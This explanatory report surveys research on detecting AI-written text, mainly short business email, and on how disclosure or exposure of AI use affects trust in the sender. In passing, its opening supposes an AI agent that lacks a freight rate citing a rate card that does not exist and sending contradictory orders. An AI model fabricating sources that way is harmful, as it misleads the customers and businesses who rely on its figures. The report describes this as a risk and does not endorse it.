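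(2% + 0.5%) ÷ (2% + 0.05%) ≈ 1.2

If she started with a 10% probability that an AI wrote the quote, she should raise it to about 12%, rather than the 53% that a ratio of 10 would justify.

She can ask the wholesaler where the charge came from. If somebody finds $71.50 on an old rate card, she learns nothing about who wrote the quote. If a person searches properly and finds no source, the ratio is back near 10. But the same agent may answer her question, and if it still has no freight rate, it could easily cite a rate card that doesn't exist.

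## How well people and software recognise AI-written messages

Most people do little better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The best detection software does much better on passages of several hundred words, but it makes more mistakes on texts as short as most business emails. Hardly anyone has tested the software on email.

### Readers who know they are looking for AI

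Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The studies reported 24 accuracy figures for text, and only two were clearly above the 50% that guessing would produce. Hungarian readers of short narratives scored 66%, and people chatting with a partner they knew might be an AI scored 85%. Most other results were close to chance. For example, consumers got 53% right on restaurant reviews, and medical school admissions staff got 56% right on applicants' personal statements.

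The count of two slightly understates readers' ability, because Ramos based each study's margin of error on the number of readers, however many texts each of them judged. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But with a sample of two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so their result doesn't count as better than chance. The review supports the weaker conclusion that the average reader is unreliable and a few readers may be very good.

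*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, gives the best explanation of why the average reader does so badly. In six experiments, 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found in job, dating and home-rental profiles. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers made almost no difference, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

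They tended to agree with each other, though, because they used the same cues, many of which were wrong.

| Feature of the text | What readers concluded | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | AI 5% more likely | AI 15% less likely |
| Nonsensical content | AI 10.5% more likely | AI 23% more likely |
| Repetition | AI 8% more likely | AI 47% more likely |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
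| First person, family topics | Human | Neither |

A rule that used only nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. When Jakesch and colleagues picked out AI profiles with the features that readers trusted, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

The AI models in these experiments are several generations old. Nonsense is much rarer in AI text now, so one of the few cues that helped those readers has probably lost most of its value. The mistake about grammar matters more for business email. Readers who take a clumsy sentence as a sign of AI are wrong, because it suggests a human writer.

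### Five people who use AI every day

Some readers are far better than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-written. Four of the first five freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing, and they caught 57% of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI. The fifth, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

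The vote accounts for a good part of that result. Individually, the experts were wrong on about 9% of the articles on average. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of the five would be wrong together with probability

10 × 0.09³ × 0.91² + 5 × 0.09⁴ × 0.91 + 0.09⁵ ≈ 0.6%

which is about two articles in 300. One expert missed 25 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and the others nearly always outvoted that person. A clerk reading her email has no panel to outvote her.

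The two findings don't conflict, because Ramos mostly counted ordinary readers, and the ordinary readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues did just as badly. The researchers deliberately chose experts who resembled someone who had already done well, so the result shows how good people can get but is little evidence of how many people are that good.

The experts mostly relied on words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on formulaic structures, such as vaguely optimistic endings. This knowledge goes out of date and doesn't always carry over between models. One expert who had never used Anthropic's Claude caught 80% of Claude's articles but also mistook 30% of the human articles in the same batch for AI writing.

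Even an expert has much less evidence to go on in an email than in an article. Suppose an AI uses one telltale word per 150 words on average. A 600-word article would contain about four of them, while roughly three out of four 40-word emails would contain none. An order confirmation also lacks the kind of conclusion in which vague optimism could appear. The untrained readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, but most business email has a neutral tone whoever writes it.

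Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help people recognise AI-written text. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people to judge advice about diabetes and back pain. Those who had the condition were no better at recognising AI advice, and neither were those who had received some training. Similarly, a buyer who has ordered lamps for twenty years may quickly notice a wrong price but still be unable to recognise AI prose.

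In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with the help of a chatbot. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and picked the one "written by a human". In 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. This figure is not an accuracy score, because both groups used a chatbot.

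Both writers in each pair had used the same chatbot, and both groups had mostly pasted in its text with few changes. Most pairs therefore had no right answer, and 54% measures only how often the judges preferred the warned writer. Even this small preference is uncertain, because Tabach's statistical test treats the 1,999 choices as independent when they concern only 41 texts, each appearing in nearly 100 comparisons on average. A few unusually natural texts by warned writers could have produced the whole effect. Tabach also found no difference in vocabulary, sentence structure or pronouns that would explain it.

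### Readers who have no reason to look

Nearly all of these readers knew that some of the texts came from an AI, while a clerk checking email for order numbers may not suspect it. In the chat study, participants who knew in advance that their partner might be an AI scored 85%, and those who didn't scored only 52%. The study was small, with 21 women listed as participants, but the gap is large.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people suspect AI when nobody mentions it. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, which averaged 232 words. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the email, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest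 nothing about its origin.

The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected AI. They inferred it from ratings of Alex's character, because people rate a sender lower when they know that AI wrote the message. If the rating of people who are unsure is a weighted average of the ratings of people who know, then

implied probability of AI = (unsure − human) ÷ (AI − human)

On the study's standardised scale, Alex's average rating was 0.39 when participants knew that Alex had written the email, −0.94 when they knew that AI had, and 0.13 when they knew it could be either. The implied probability that AI wrote the email is (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39), or about 20%. Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the email gave Alex 0.43, slightly above the 0.39 for confirmed human writing, so their implied probability is zero.

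These people knew that AI writing was common, but they didn't apply this to Alex. On average, they guessed that 32% of Americans used AI at least weekly to write or edit messages, and 46% of the group had done so themselves in the previous two weeks.

The measure is indirect, since someone who suspected AI and didn't mind would look the same as someone who suspected nothing. The scenarios were also imaginary. Still, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment with 654 people seven months later gave the same result. Participants who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than the rest. Frequent users may be best able to recognise AI text, as Russell and colleagues found, but they don't seem to try unless something prompts them.

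A concrete mistake can make readers suspect that an AI wrote a text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked at 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Only 38 (4.4%) included a suspicion that an AI had written the book, and 13 of those were about books on generative AI. For all other books the share was about 3%. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. Others gave specific evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Nobody checked whether they were right, and some readers who suspected AI presumably didn't write a review. A leftover drafting note in an email is the same sort of evidence, and it would probably raise suspicion in a reader who would never have wondered about the prose.

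### How detection software works

Most detectors score a text and label it AI-written if the score is above a threshold. They calculate the score in one of two main ways.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect many texts of known origin and adjust a neural network until it scores AI texts high and human texts low. Pangram, a commercial detector, is built this way. Its developers also search for human texts that the network wrongly flags as AI-written and train it further on those.

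A probability-based detector uses an existing language model. The detector runs a finished text through that model and checks how probable each token was. The simplest score is the average of the logarithms:

score = [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing because models usually choose likely tokens more consistently than people do. Binoculars, a free detector, compares how well two related language models predict the text. Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, says that GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on how predictable the words are and how much this varies through the text.

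The score is an average, so it is less reliable for short texts, just as an average of ten coin tosses is less reliable than an average of two hundred. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to false positives, which are human texts that the detector calls AI. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human texts that are 200 tokens long. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the threshold will flag a share of

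1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n ÷ 200))

of those with n tokens. Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above the mean, and 2.33 is the value that leaves 1% above it. At 50 tokens, the length of a short email, the share is 12.2%.

Real detectors only partly follow this formula. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of human texts of 10 tokens. The simple score above rated short texts as less predictable, so it flagged only 1% of the human ones, but it also detected hardly any AI text.

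Setting a separate threshold for each length keeps false positives near 5%, but it doesn't make up for the lack of information in a short text. The table shows the results for Binoculars, the best of the three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the share of AI texts flagged divided by the share of human texts flagged.

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
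|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 21.6% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.1% | 29.3% | 7.1 |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 8.7 |

Formulaic wording causes a different problem, because a sentence like "Please find attached our invoice" is predictable whoever types it. When Janga and Zhan applied one threshold for the simple score to human texts of 50 tokens, it flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages as AI-written, so the type of text can matter as much as who wrote it. Sometimes an AI agent and a clerk will confirm an order in exactly the same words, and no detector can tell from the text which email the AI wrote.

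It is also unclear how a detector should label a jointly written email, such as the purchasing manager's blunt note that a chatbot made courteous. GPTZero and Pangram have a "mixed" label, which would suit a lot of business email but deserves the least trust of their labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors labelled very few pre-ChatGPT essays "AI", though the false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted too. Counting "mixed" labels and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold.

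People who set out to evade detectors can often do so.

### Error rates by length

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), is the most useful independent comparison of commercial detectors by text length. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. The long passages were novel excerpts (967 words on average) and résumés (790), the medium ones were news articles (460) and blog posts (199), and the short ones were restaurant reviews (133) and product reviews (80). A false negative is an AI text that the detector classifies as human. Each range below covers the different genres and, for false negatives, the four AI models.

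| Passages | GPTZero false positives | GPTZero false negatives | Pangram false positives | Pangram false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% |
| Short | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Under 50 words | 1.7–3.3% | 0–20.0% | 0–2.5% | 0–6.7% |

The last row leaves out news because, judging by the percentages, only nine news passages were that short. GPTZero missed four of the nine written by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed two. A third commercial detector, OriginalityAI, would not score some of the passages under 50 words. RoBERTa, an old free classifier, flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts as AI-written in the main test, so results depend heavily on the choice of detector.

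These figures are probably better than a firm would get with its own mail. The passages included no emails and no jointly written texts. Jabarian and Imas also chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they used to measure errors. With thresholds tuned this way, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.5% of AI passages in any genre, but with a fixed threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

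Newer versions look at least as good on longer texts. Epoch AI tested detectors that were current in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages generated from a simple prompt. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would still flag none out of 495 about one time in twenty, so a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional false accusations. The passages were also many times longer than a typical order confirmation.

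Published accuracy figures also call for caution because they can vary widely between studies of the same detector. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) compare the AUROC scores reported for Fast-DetectGPT, a probability-based detector. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's inventors reported 0.99, while three later papers by other researchers reported 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. The later tests may have used harder texts or newer AI models, but a firm's email could easily be harder too.

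### What a flag is worth

As with any other cue, the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the messages are AI-written, so a false positive rate of 3% doesn't mean that 97% of flags are correct.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 short supplier emails, 100 of them AI-written, using a detector with a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 12%. GPTZero had roughly these error rates on product reviews of under 50 words when Claude Opus 4 wrote the AI-generated ones.

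| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Human-written | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 115 flags, 27 (almost one in four) are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 emails were AI-written, the detector would flag about 18 of them and 29 human ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. In either case, an email that passes the check is very likely to be human, mainly because most of the emails were written by humans to begin with.

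Checking every email also gives a detector more chances to be wrong about the same person. If each check has an independent 3% chance of a false positive, a clerk who writes 50 emails has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of getting at least one false flag. In practice the errors won't be independent, because people keep their writing habits, so some clerks will never get a false flag and others will get them often.

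A second detector can rule out most false flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test of two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If their mistakes were also unrelated on the supplier emails, a second detector with the same 3% false-flag rate would confirm only about one of the 27 false flags. That may not hold for short emails, where one stock phrase could mislead both detectors.

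### Estimates for whole collections

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written without classifying individual texts. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates this share for consumer complaints, job postings and press releases. To learn how AI wording differs, the researchers had a language model condense old complaints to their main points and then expand them into full complaints. They could then compare the language of newer complaints with the originals and the AI versions.

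A simplified version with a single word shows the principle. Suppose, with invented figures, that "additionally" appears in 2% of human complaints and 12% of AI ones, and that it appears in 4% of this month's complaints. If α is the share that AI wrote, then

4% = α × 12% + (1 − α) × 2%

and α is 20%. The real method uses a lot of words at once and makes the estimate from up to 2,000 documents a month.

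The word is far less useful for judging a single complaint. Of 1,000 complaints, 200 are AI-written. "Additionally" appears in 24 of those and in 16 of the 800 human-written ones. Someone who accused every customer who used the word would be wrong 16 times out of 40 and would miss 176 of the 200 AI-written complaints. The estimate for the whole collection can still be accurate, because it needs only the total number of complaints containing the word. A company could therefore estimate that a fifth of its incoming mail is AI-written without knowing which messages are.

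*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that the method overestimated the share of AI text by about two percentage points in a test on complaints from before ChatGPT. It estimated 1.8% when the true share was zero, and 4.6% when it was 2.5%. An error of that size hardly matters for the estimate of 18% for recent complaints. It would matter much more for the estimate of only about 3% for LinkedIn job postings, although that estimate did rise after ChatGPT came out.

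### False accusations

Ordinary readers may cause more false accusations than good software. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, untrained readers called about half of the human-written articles AI, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Most people don't check their email for AI writing, which protects senders from such mistakes. If a manager tells staff to watch for AI-written messages, senders lose that protection, and the staff get no better at recognising AI writing.

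People writing in a second language are at particular risk of having their writing mistaken for AI. Probability-based detectors flag predictable text, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose common words and safe phrases. Janga and Zhan cite earlier research in which several detectors flagged non-native English writing as AI. They also cite a 2026 study of 13 detectors and 135,389 pairs of documents, in which false positive rates on human text ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Editing style was a confounding factor in that study, so language background may not explain all of the difference.

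The low error rates of the best commercial detectors may not hold for people writing in a second language. Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and Jabarian and Imas don't report separate results for second-language writers. Detectors could wrongly flag emails from a supplier in Turin who writes careful, simple English much more often than these averages suggest. Janga and Zhan, who didn't test second-language writing, recommend separate thresholds and tests for such groups. Some second-language writers also use AI to correct their English. Flagging their emails as AI-written may be correct about the use of AI but still mislead readers about who decided what the emails should say.

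Short texts increase the risk of false positives in other languages too. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of writing in Kazakh, a detector with an ordinary threshold flagged 26.9% of human texts cut to 50 words. Training it on shorter texts reduced this to 13.2%, and also setting a threshold for that length reduced it to 1.3%. A firm that buys a detector should therefore ask for its false positive rate on texts as short as the firm's own emails.

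Someone who is falsely flagged has little to argue against, because most detectors give a score without reasons. Creo and Ranganath describe students so worried about false accusations that they add typos or simplify their writing, and some run their own text through software that promises to make AI text sound human. A supplier is in a slightly better position than a student, because he can point to the order, the delivery note and a colleague who remembers the phone call. His customer also probably cares more about whether the price is right than about whether AI wrote the message.

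### Messages with mistakes in them

Almost all of these tests of people and software used single texts that were complete and fairly clean, with no order history or earlier email from the same sender for comparison. They hardly measure whether a bakery's clerk would recognise an AI agent after four contradictory orders in one morning. She might do much better than 50% because she can see the contradictions, or she might attribute them to a disorganised café.

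An ordinary detector would miss the contradictions if it scored the four emails one by one, since each could be short, polite and unremarkable. Even given the whole thread, a detector that scores how predictable the words are isn't designed to check whether 14 loaves in one email became 40 in another.

Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, flags passages as suspicious and gives reasons that the reader can check. In one example, it flagged an AI-written explanation of a file-sharing system that described two servers and then made one of them both the server and the client. This contradiction was within a single text, but the same approach might work on an email thread. TELL would still have to distinguish contradictions caused by an AI agent losing its notes from those caused by two clerks sharing a mailbox.

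## How AI use changes trust in the sender

Using AI can reduce a recipient's trust in the sender only if the recipient knows or suspects it. Zhu and Molnar found that most people who get an ordinary email don't suspect AI use. The others may have guessed from a mistake, heard it from the sender, or caught the sender using it, and their reactions vary.

### Four states of knowledge

Suppose a purchasing manager gets a chatbot to write her reply to a supplier. The supplier can then be in one of four states:

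- *No suspicion*: he assumes that she wrote it.
- *Suspicion*: a wrong name or an odd phrase makes him wonder, but he doesn't know.
- *Disclosure*: she tells him, perhaps in a line under her signature.
- *Exposure*: he finds a chatbot's leftover remark in the email, or her colleague lets it slip.

In many experiments, the researchers themselves tell participants that AI wrote a message, so the sender has neither admitted it nor been caught. These experiments measure how people react to the AI use itself, apart from any credit for honesty or penalty for hiding it.

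AI can make a sender look better as long as nobody suspects its use. Liu and colleagues describe research by Hohenstein and colleagues in which people chatted in pairs, some of them with software that suggested short replies. The suggestions made the messages more positive and improved partners' opinions of each other, but people thought worse of a partner they suspected of using them. The second result is hard to interpret because some partners may have aroused suspicion by seeming cold.

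One person whom Liu and colleagues interviewed would be unhappy to learn that AI had written an email, but would think the same email was a good one if it "just popped up in my inbox".

### A manager's congratulations

*Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Cardon and Coman with 1,158 full-time professionals in the US. Each participant saw one of eight versions of a scenario about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or a supervisor. The AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the text from a short prompt, which some versions showed. Participants learned of the AI use from the researchers' scenario, so they did not have to detect it themselves.

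| Share of participants who agreed | Little AI help | Much AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not shown) |
| The supervisor was sincere | over 80% | about 40% |

If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 145 people saw each version, and chance could shift a figure near 40% by roughly 8 percentage points, far less than the fall in sincerity.

Participants rated the heavily AI-assisted versions of the email as effective as the others, and sometimes slightly more so. Most also said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for this kind of message, even heavily. But some called it "lazy" or "dishonest", and Cardon said he was most surprised by how strongly people felt. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman thinks managers risk their trustworthiness when they use medium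 to high levels of AI help, though light editing seems to be safe.

Participants judged their own AI use more kindly than their supervisor's. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people also heavily overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. Some of the difference in judgment may be reasonable. Someone who imagines sending the email knows that she means the congratulations, but she has to infer whether her supervisor does. The supervisor's power over her may also contribute, and Cardon and Coman did not test an email from a colleague of equal rank. A manager who asks himself whether he would mind an AI-written email is likely to underestimate how much his staff mind.

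A congratulatory email is also an extreme case, because it contains little besides goodwill. Participants found AI less suitable for praise and support than for factual updates and routine reminders, which make up much of business correspondence.

### A clue, and the message after it

Cao and Li published two experiments on suspicion in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026) summarises them. The participants, mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24, played a teacher. In one experiment, 546 judged a student's apology, and in the other, 561 judged a letter of thanks. The message carried a clear cue that AI was involved, an ambiguous cue or no cue.

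Participants found messages with a cue less sincere, and the clearer the cue, the larger the effect. Cao and Li measured its size with partial eta squared:

ηp² = variation due to the cue ÷ (variation due to the cue + unexplained variation)

The effect size was 0.138 for apologies and 0.089 for thanks, so the cue accounted for about 14% and 9% of the variation in sincerity ratings, excluding variation explained by the experiments' other factors. Lee calls these effects medium or larger by the standards of social science. The ambiguous cue made readers suspect AI use, while a cue clear enough to remove all doubt comes closer to revealing it. The larger effect of clear cues may therefore come partly from readers' certainty.

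Participants who first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of the next message, even though it contained no sign of AI use. This suspicion made the message seem less sincere and, in the experiment on thanks, made participants less willing to return the kindness.

In three experiments with Airbnb profiles, published in 2019, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues found that participants mistrusted hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. They called this the Replicant Effect. If every host used AI, AI use would not distinguish one host from another. Business inboxes today also contain a mixture of human and AI writing.

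In Cao and Li's version, people become suspicious of a sender who gave them no reason to be. If that happens in offices, a training video about AI-written email may make a company's buyers more suspicious of a supplier who types every word himself. One sender's obvious chatbot mistake might also make them suspicious of the next sender. The evidence comes from role play by students, and Lee points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts in a real relationship.

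### Owning up and getting caught

Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) is the main work on disclosure and exposure, and it covers tasks from communications to analysis and art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in all of them disclosure tended to lower trust. Glessmer (2025) describes one experiment in which students trusted a teacher less if the teacher disclosed grading a test with AI than if the teacher credited an assistant or said nothing.

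Trust fell further when participants learned of the AI use from somebody else than when the user admitted it. An exposed sender has to answer for both using AI and keeping quiet about it.

The difference in trust between disclosing something and being found out isn't specific to AI. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) compared companies that revealed bad news about themselves with companies whose bad news came from a third party. In three experiments, people found the companies that revealed it themselves more trustworthy, though the news was the same.

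A sender who cares only about trust therefore faces a gamble. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost through exposure and p the chance of exposure. Silence costs less on average if

p × E < D, or p < D ÷ E

Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing AI use lowers trust in the sender by half a point on a seven-point scale, and being exposed lowers it by a full point. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance may be low for one email, but it grows over a long correspondence. If each email independently has a 1% chance of revealing AI use, the chance of exposure over 69 emails is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. An agent that sends four contradictory orders in a morning could reach 50% much sooner.

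The calculation leaves out whether the customer has a right to know. It also assumes that D and E are fixed, although a customer of ten years may react worse to exposure than a study participant who has just been introduced to a fictional sender.

### Effort, authenticity and legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) divides legitimacy into three judgments. Typicality is whether people normally do the work this way. Commitment is whether the person takes responsibility and makes an effort. Authenticity is whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgment. They argue that disclosing AI use makes the work seem unusual, which leads people to doubt the sender's commitment and authenticity and trust the sender less.

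They began with written interviews, asking 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources tells them she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and only those 76 explained why. Their comments matched the theory well. Some wrote that using AI was not common practice, some that she was "taking the easy route", and some that it could seem insincere.

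The wording of the questions makes the match less impressive. Schilke and Reimann defined each kind of legitimacy for participants before asking how the acquaintance had violated it. One definition mentioned "common practice", another mentioned doing a job "properly", and the third mentioned being "sincere", so it's not surprising that the answers did too. ChatGPT then scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores without coding the answers themselves. The questions also asked about the acquaintance's "disclosure", whereas most of the quoted comments object to her using ChatGPT at all.

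The experiment that followed is better evidence. Disclosure lowered all three judgments as well as trust, and a replication found the same pattern. But the researchers controlled only the disclosure. A participant who distrusted the manager for some other reason might then have rated her as less committed, so the claim that the judgments changed before trust did rests largely on theory.

This account includes effort under commitment. The dispute is over whether AI use has to seem unusual before it damages trust, and in a simpler explanation it doesn't. A warm note is evidence that a manager cares only if managers who care are more likely to send one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of caring managers and 10% of indifferent ones would write such a note themselves. The likelihood ratio is 6, so an employee who thought it equally likely that her manager cared or didn't should become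 86% confident that the manager cares. If a chatbot makes the note so easy that 90% of caring and 60% of indifferent managers send one, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her confidence should rise only to 60%. The note is weaker evidence because it takes less effort to send, even if using AI breaks no norm.

Using AI might damage trust less when the message is unpleasant. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports University of Michigan research in which people questioned the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. An indifferent manager has a reason to fake gratitude but rarely anger, so an angry email still reveals something about its sender even if a chatbot generated the words.

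*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from a gratitude letter to an equipment tutorial and rated the author. The researchers then told each reader that a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, was AI-generated or AI-edited, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again. GPT-4o had actually written all of the texts. Ratings generally fell after the disclosure, most steeply for social and interpersonal writing.

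Readers formed an impression first and learned about the AI later, which resembles exposure, except that nothing suggested the author had hidden it. Those who changed their minds mentioned less sincerity and effort, but also said AI was out of place in that kind of text, which sounds like a concern about legitimacy. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, which is consistent with unfamiliarity causing some of the negative reaction.

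Two other findings are evidence against the idea that the loss of trust starts with AI use seeming unusual. Most of Cardon and Coman's participants were comfortable with a supervisor's heavy use of AI, but only about 40% found the supervisor sincere. If people overestimate how much others rely on AI, as Setionago reports, they are unlikely to think AI use is rare.

In a comparison that Glessmer quotes from the 2025 paper, people trust a person who discloses AI use less than an AI agent that does the same task by itself. Effort alone can't explain this, because the agent makes none. Schilke and Reimann attribute the lower trust to the person's unclear role, since nobody can tell which part of the work she did or is responsible for.

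The effort theory seems to better explain the penalty for using AI to write thanks, apologies and congratulations, where much of the value comes from the time someone spent. The legitimacy theory better explains the penalty in grading and hiring, where people aren't looking for warmth but do expect a human to decide. Neither theory predicts much of a penalty for using AI to confirm an order of 14 loaves, if that has become a normal way to do it.

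### Emails in which AI help cost little

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) provides the best evidence that some AI use is nearly harmless. It reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Participants read a work email or social media post in which someone called JT supported remote work. The researchers then told each participant that JT had written it alone, that he had used an AI tool to refine his thoughts, or that AI had written it without his help or oversight. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the analysis covers the 547 who could correctly say afterwards who had written the text.

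| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI help lowered trust in JT by 0.79 points on social media but by only 0.15 points in the work email. The drop for the email was small enough to be chance, but with about 90 people per group, the true drop could still be as large as roughly 0.4 points. Participants were also about as willing to rely on the AI-assisted email as on the one JT wrote alone.

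The email that AI wrote alone lost 1.42 points. It was supposed to express JT's opinion, and participants had just learned that JT took no part in writing it, so they had good reason to doubt that he held that opinion. The result may not apply to an agent that confirms orders, because a delivery date doesn't express anyone's opinion. A customer might well mind the lack of oversight, though.

Participants thought it important to disclose AI use, rating this 5.40 out of 7. When asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text, they gave an average answer of 4.17, just on the positive side of neutral, though Sahebi and colleagues had expected a negative answer. Sahebi and colleagues see a paradox, since people demand disclosure and then punish the AI use it reveals. For office email, the paradox is weaker than it sounds, because the question was about someone who used AI to *help* write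 a text, and in the work email that kind of help did JT almost no harm. The researchers also disclosed JT's AI use themselves, rather than having him do it.

Earlier studies had similar findings. Coman and Cardon (2024), in *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, found that 887 working adults generally viewed AI-generated messages favourably, whether or not the AI use was disclosed. According to Sahebi and colleagues, however, participants rated the disclosed messages lower for sincerity and caring. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, found that using one of three available AI tools did not make an apology at work seem less authentic. They suggest that limited use keeps the final wording close to what the person meant to say.

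In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) tested disclosure by the sender, whose own sign-off included the words "(Edited by ChatGPT)". After exclusions, the sample was 232 people with full-time office jobs. They read exchanges at a fictional London marketing agency in which one employee asked another for advice. Before and after reading, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee who asked was to follow the advice.

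| What changed in the email | Effect on the estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| Reliable instead of unreliable sender | +20.9 |
| Strong instead of weak argument | +18.7 |
| No mention of ChatGPT instead of the sign-off | +7.2 |

The ChatGPT sign-off made the advice less persuasive, but who sent it and how good the argument was mattered far more. A reliable colleague who admits to using ChatGPT would still score nearly 14 points higher than an unreliable one who doesn't use it.

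Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared the answers with a model that applies Bayes' rule to the claim that the employee will follow the advice. The model calculates the probability of the email if the claim is true and if it is false, averaging over whether the sender is reliable and whether the argument is strong. It has no separate term for ChatGPT, so the sign-off should matter only if it changes what readers think of the sender or the argument.

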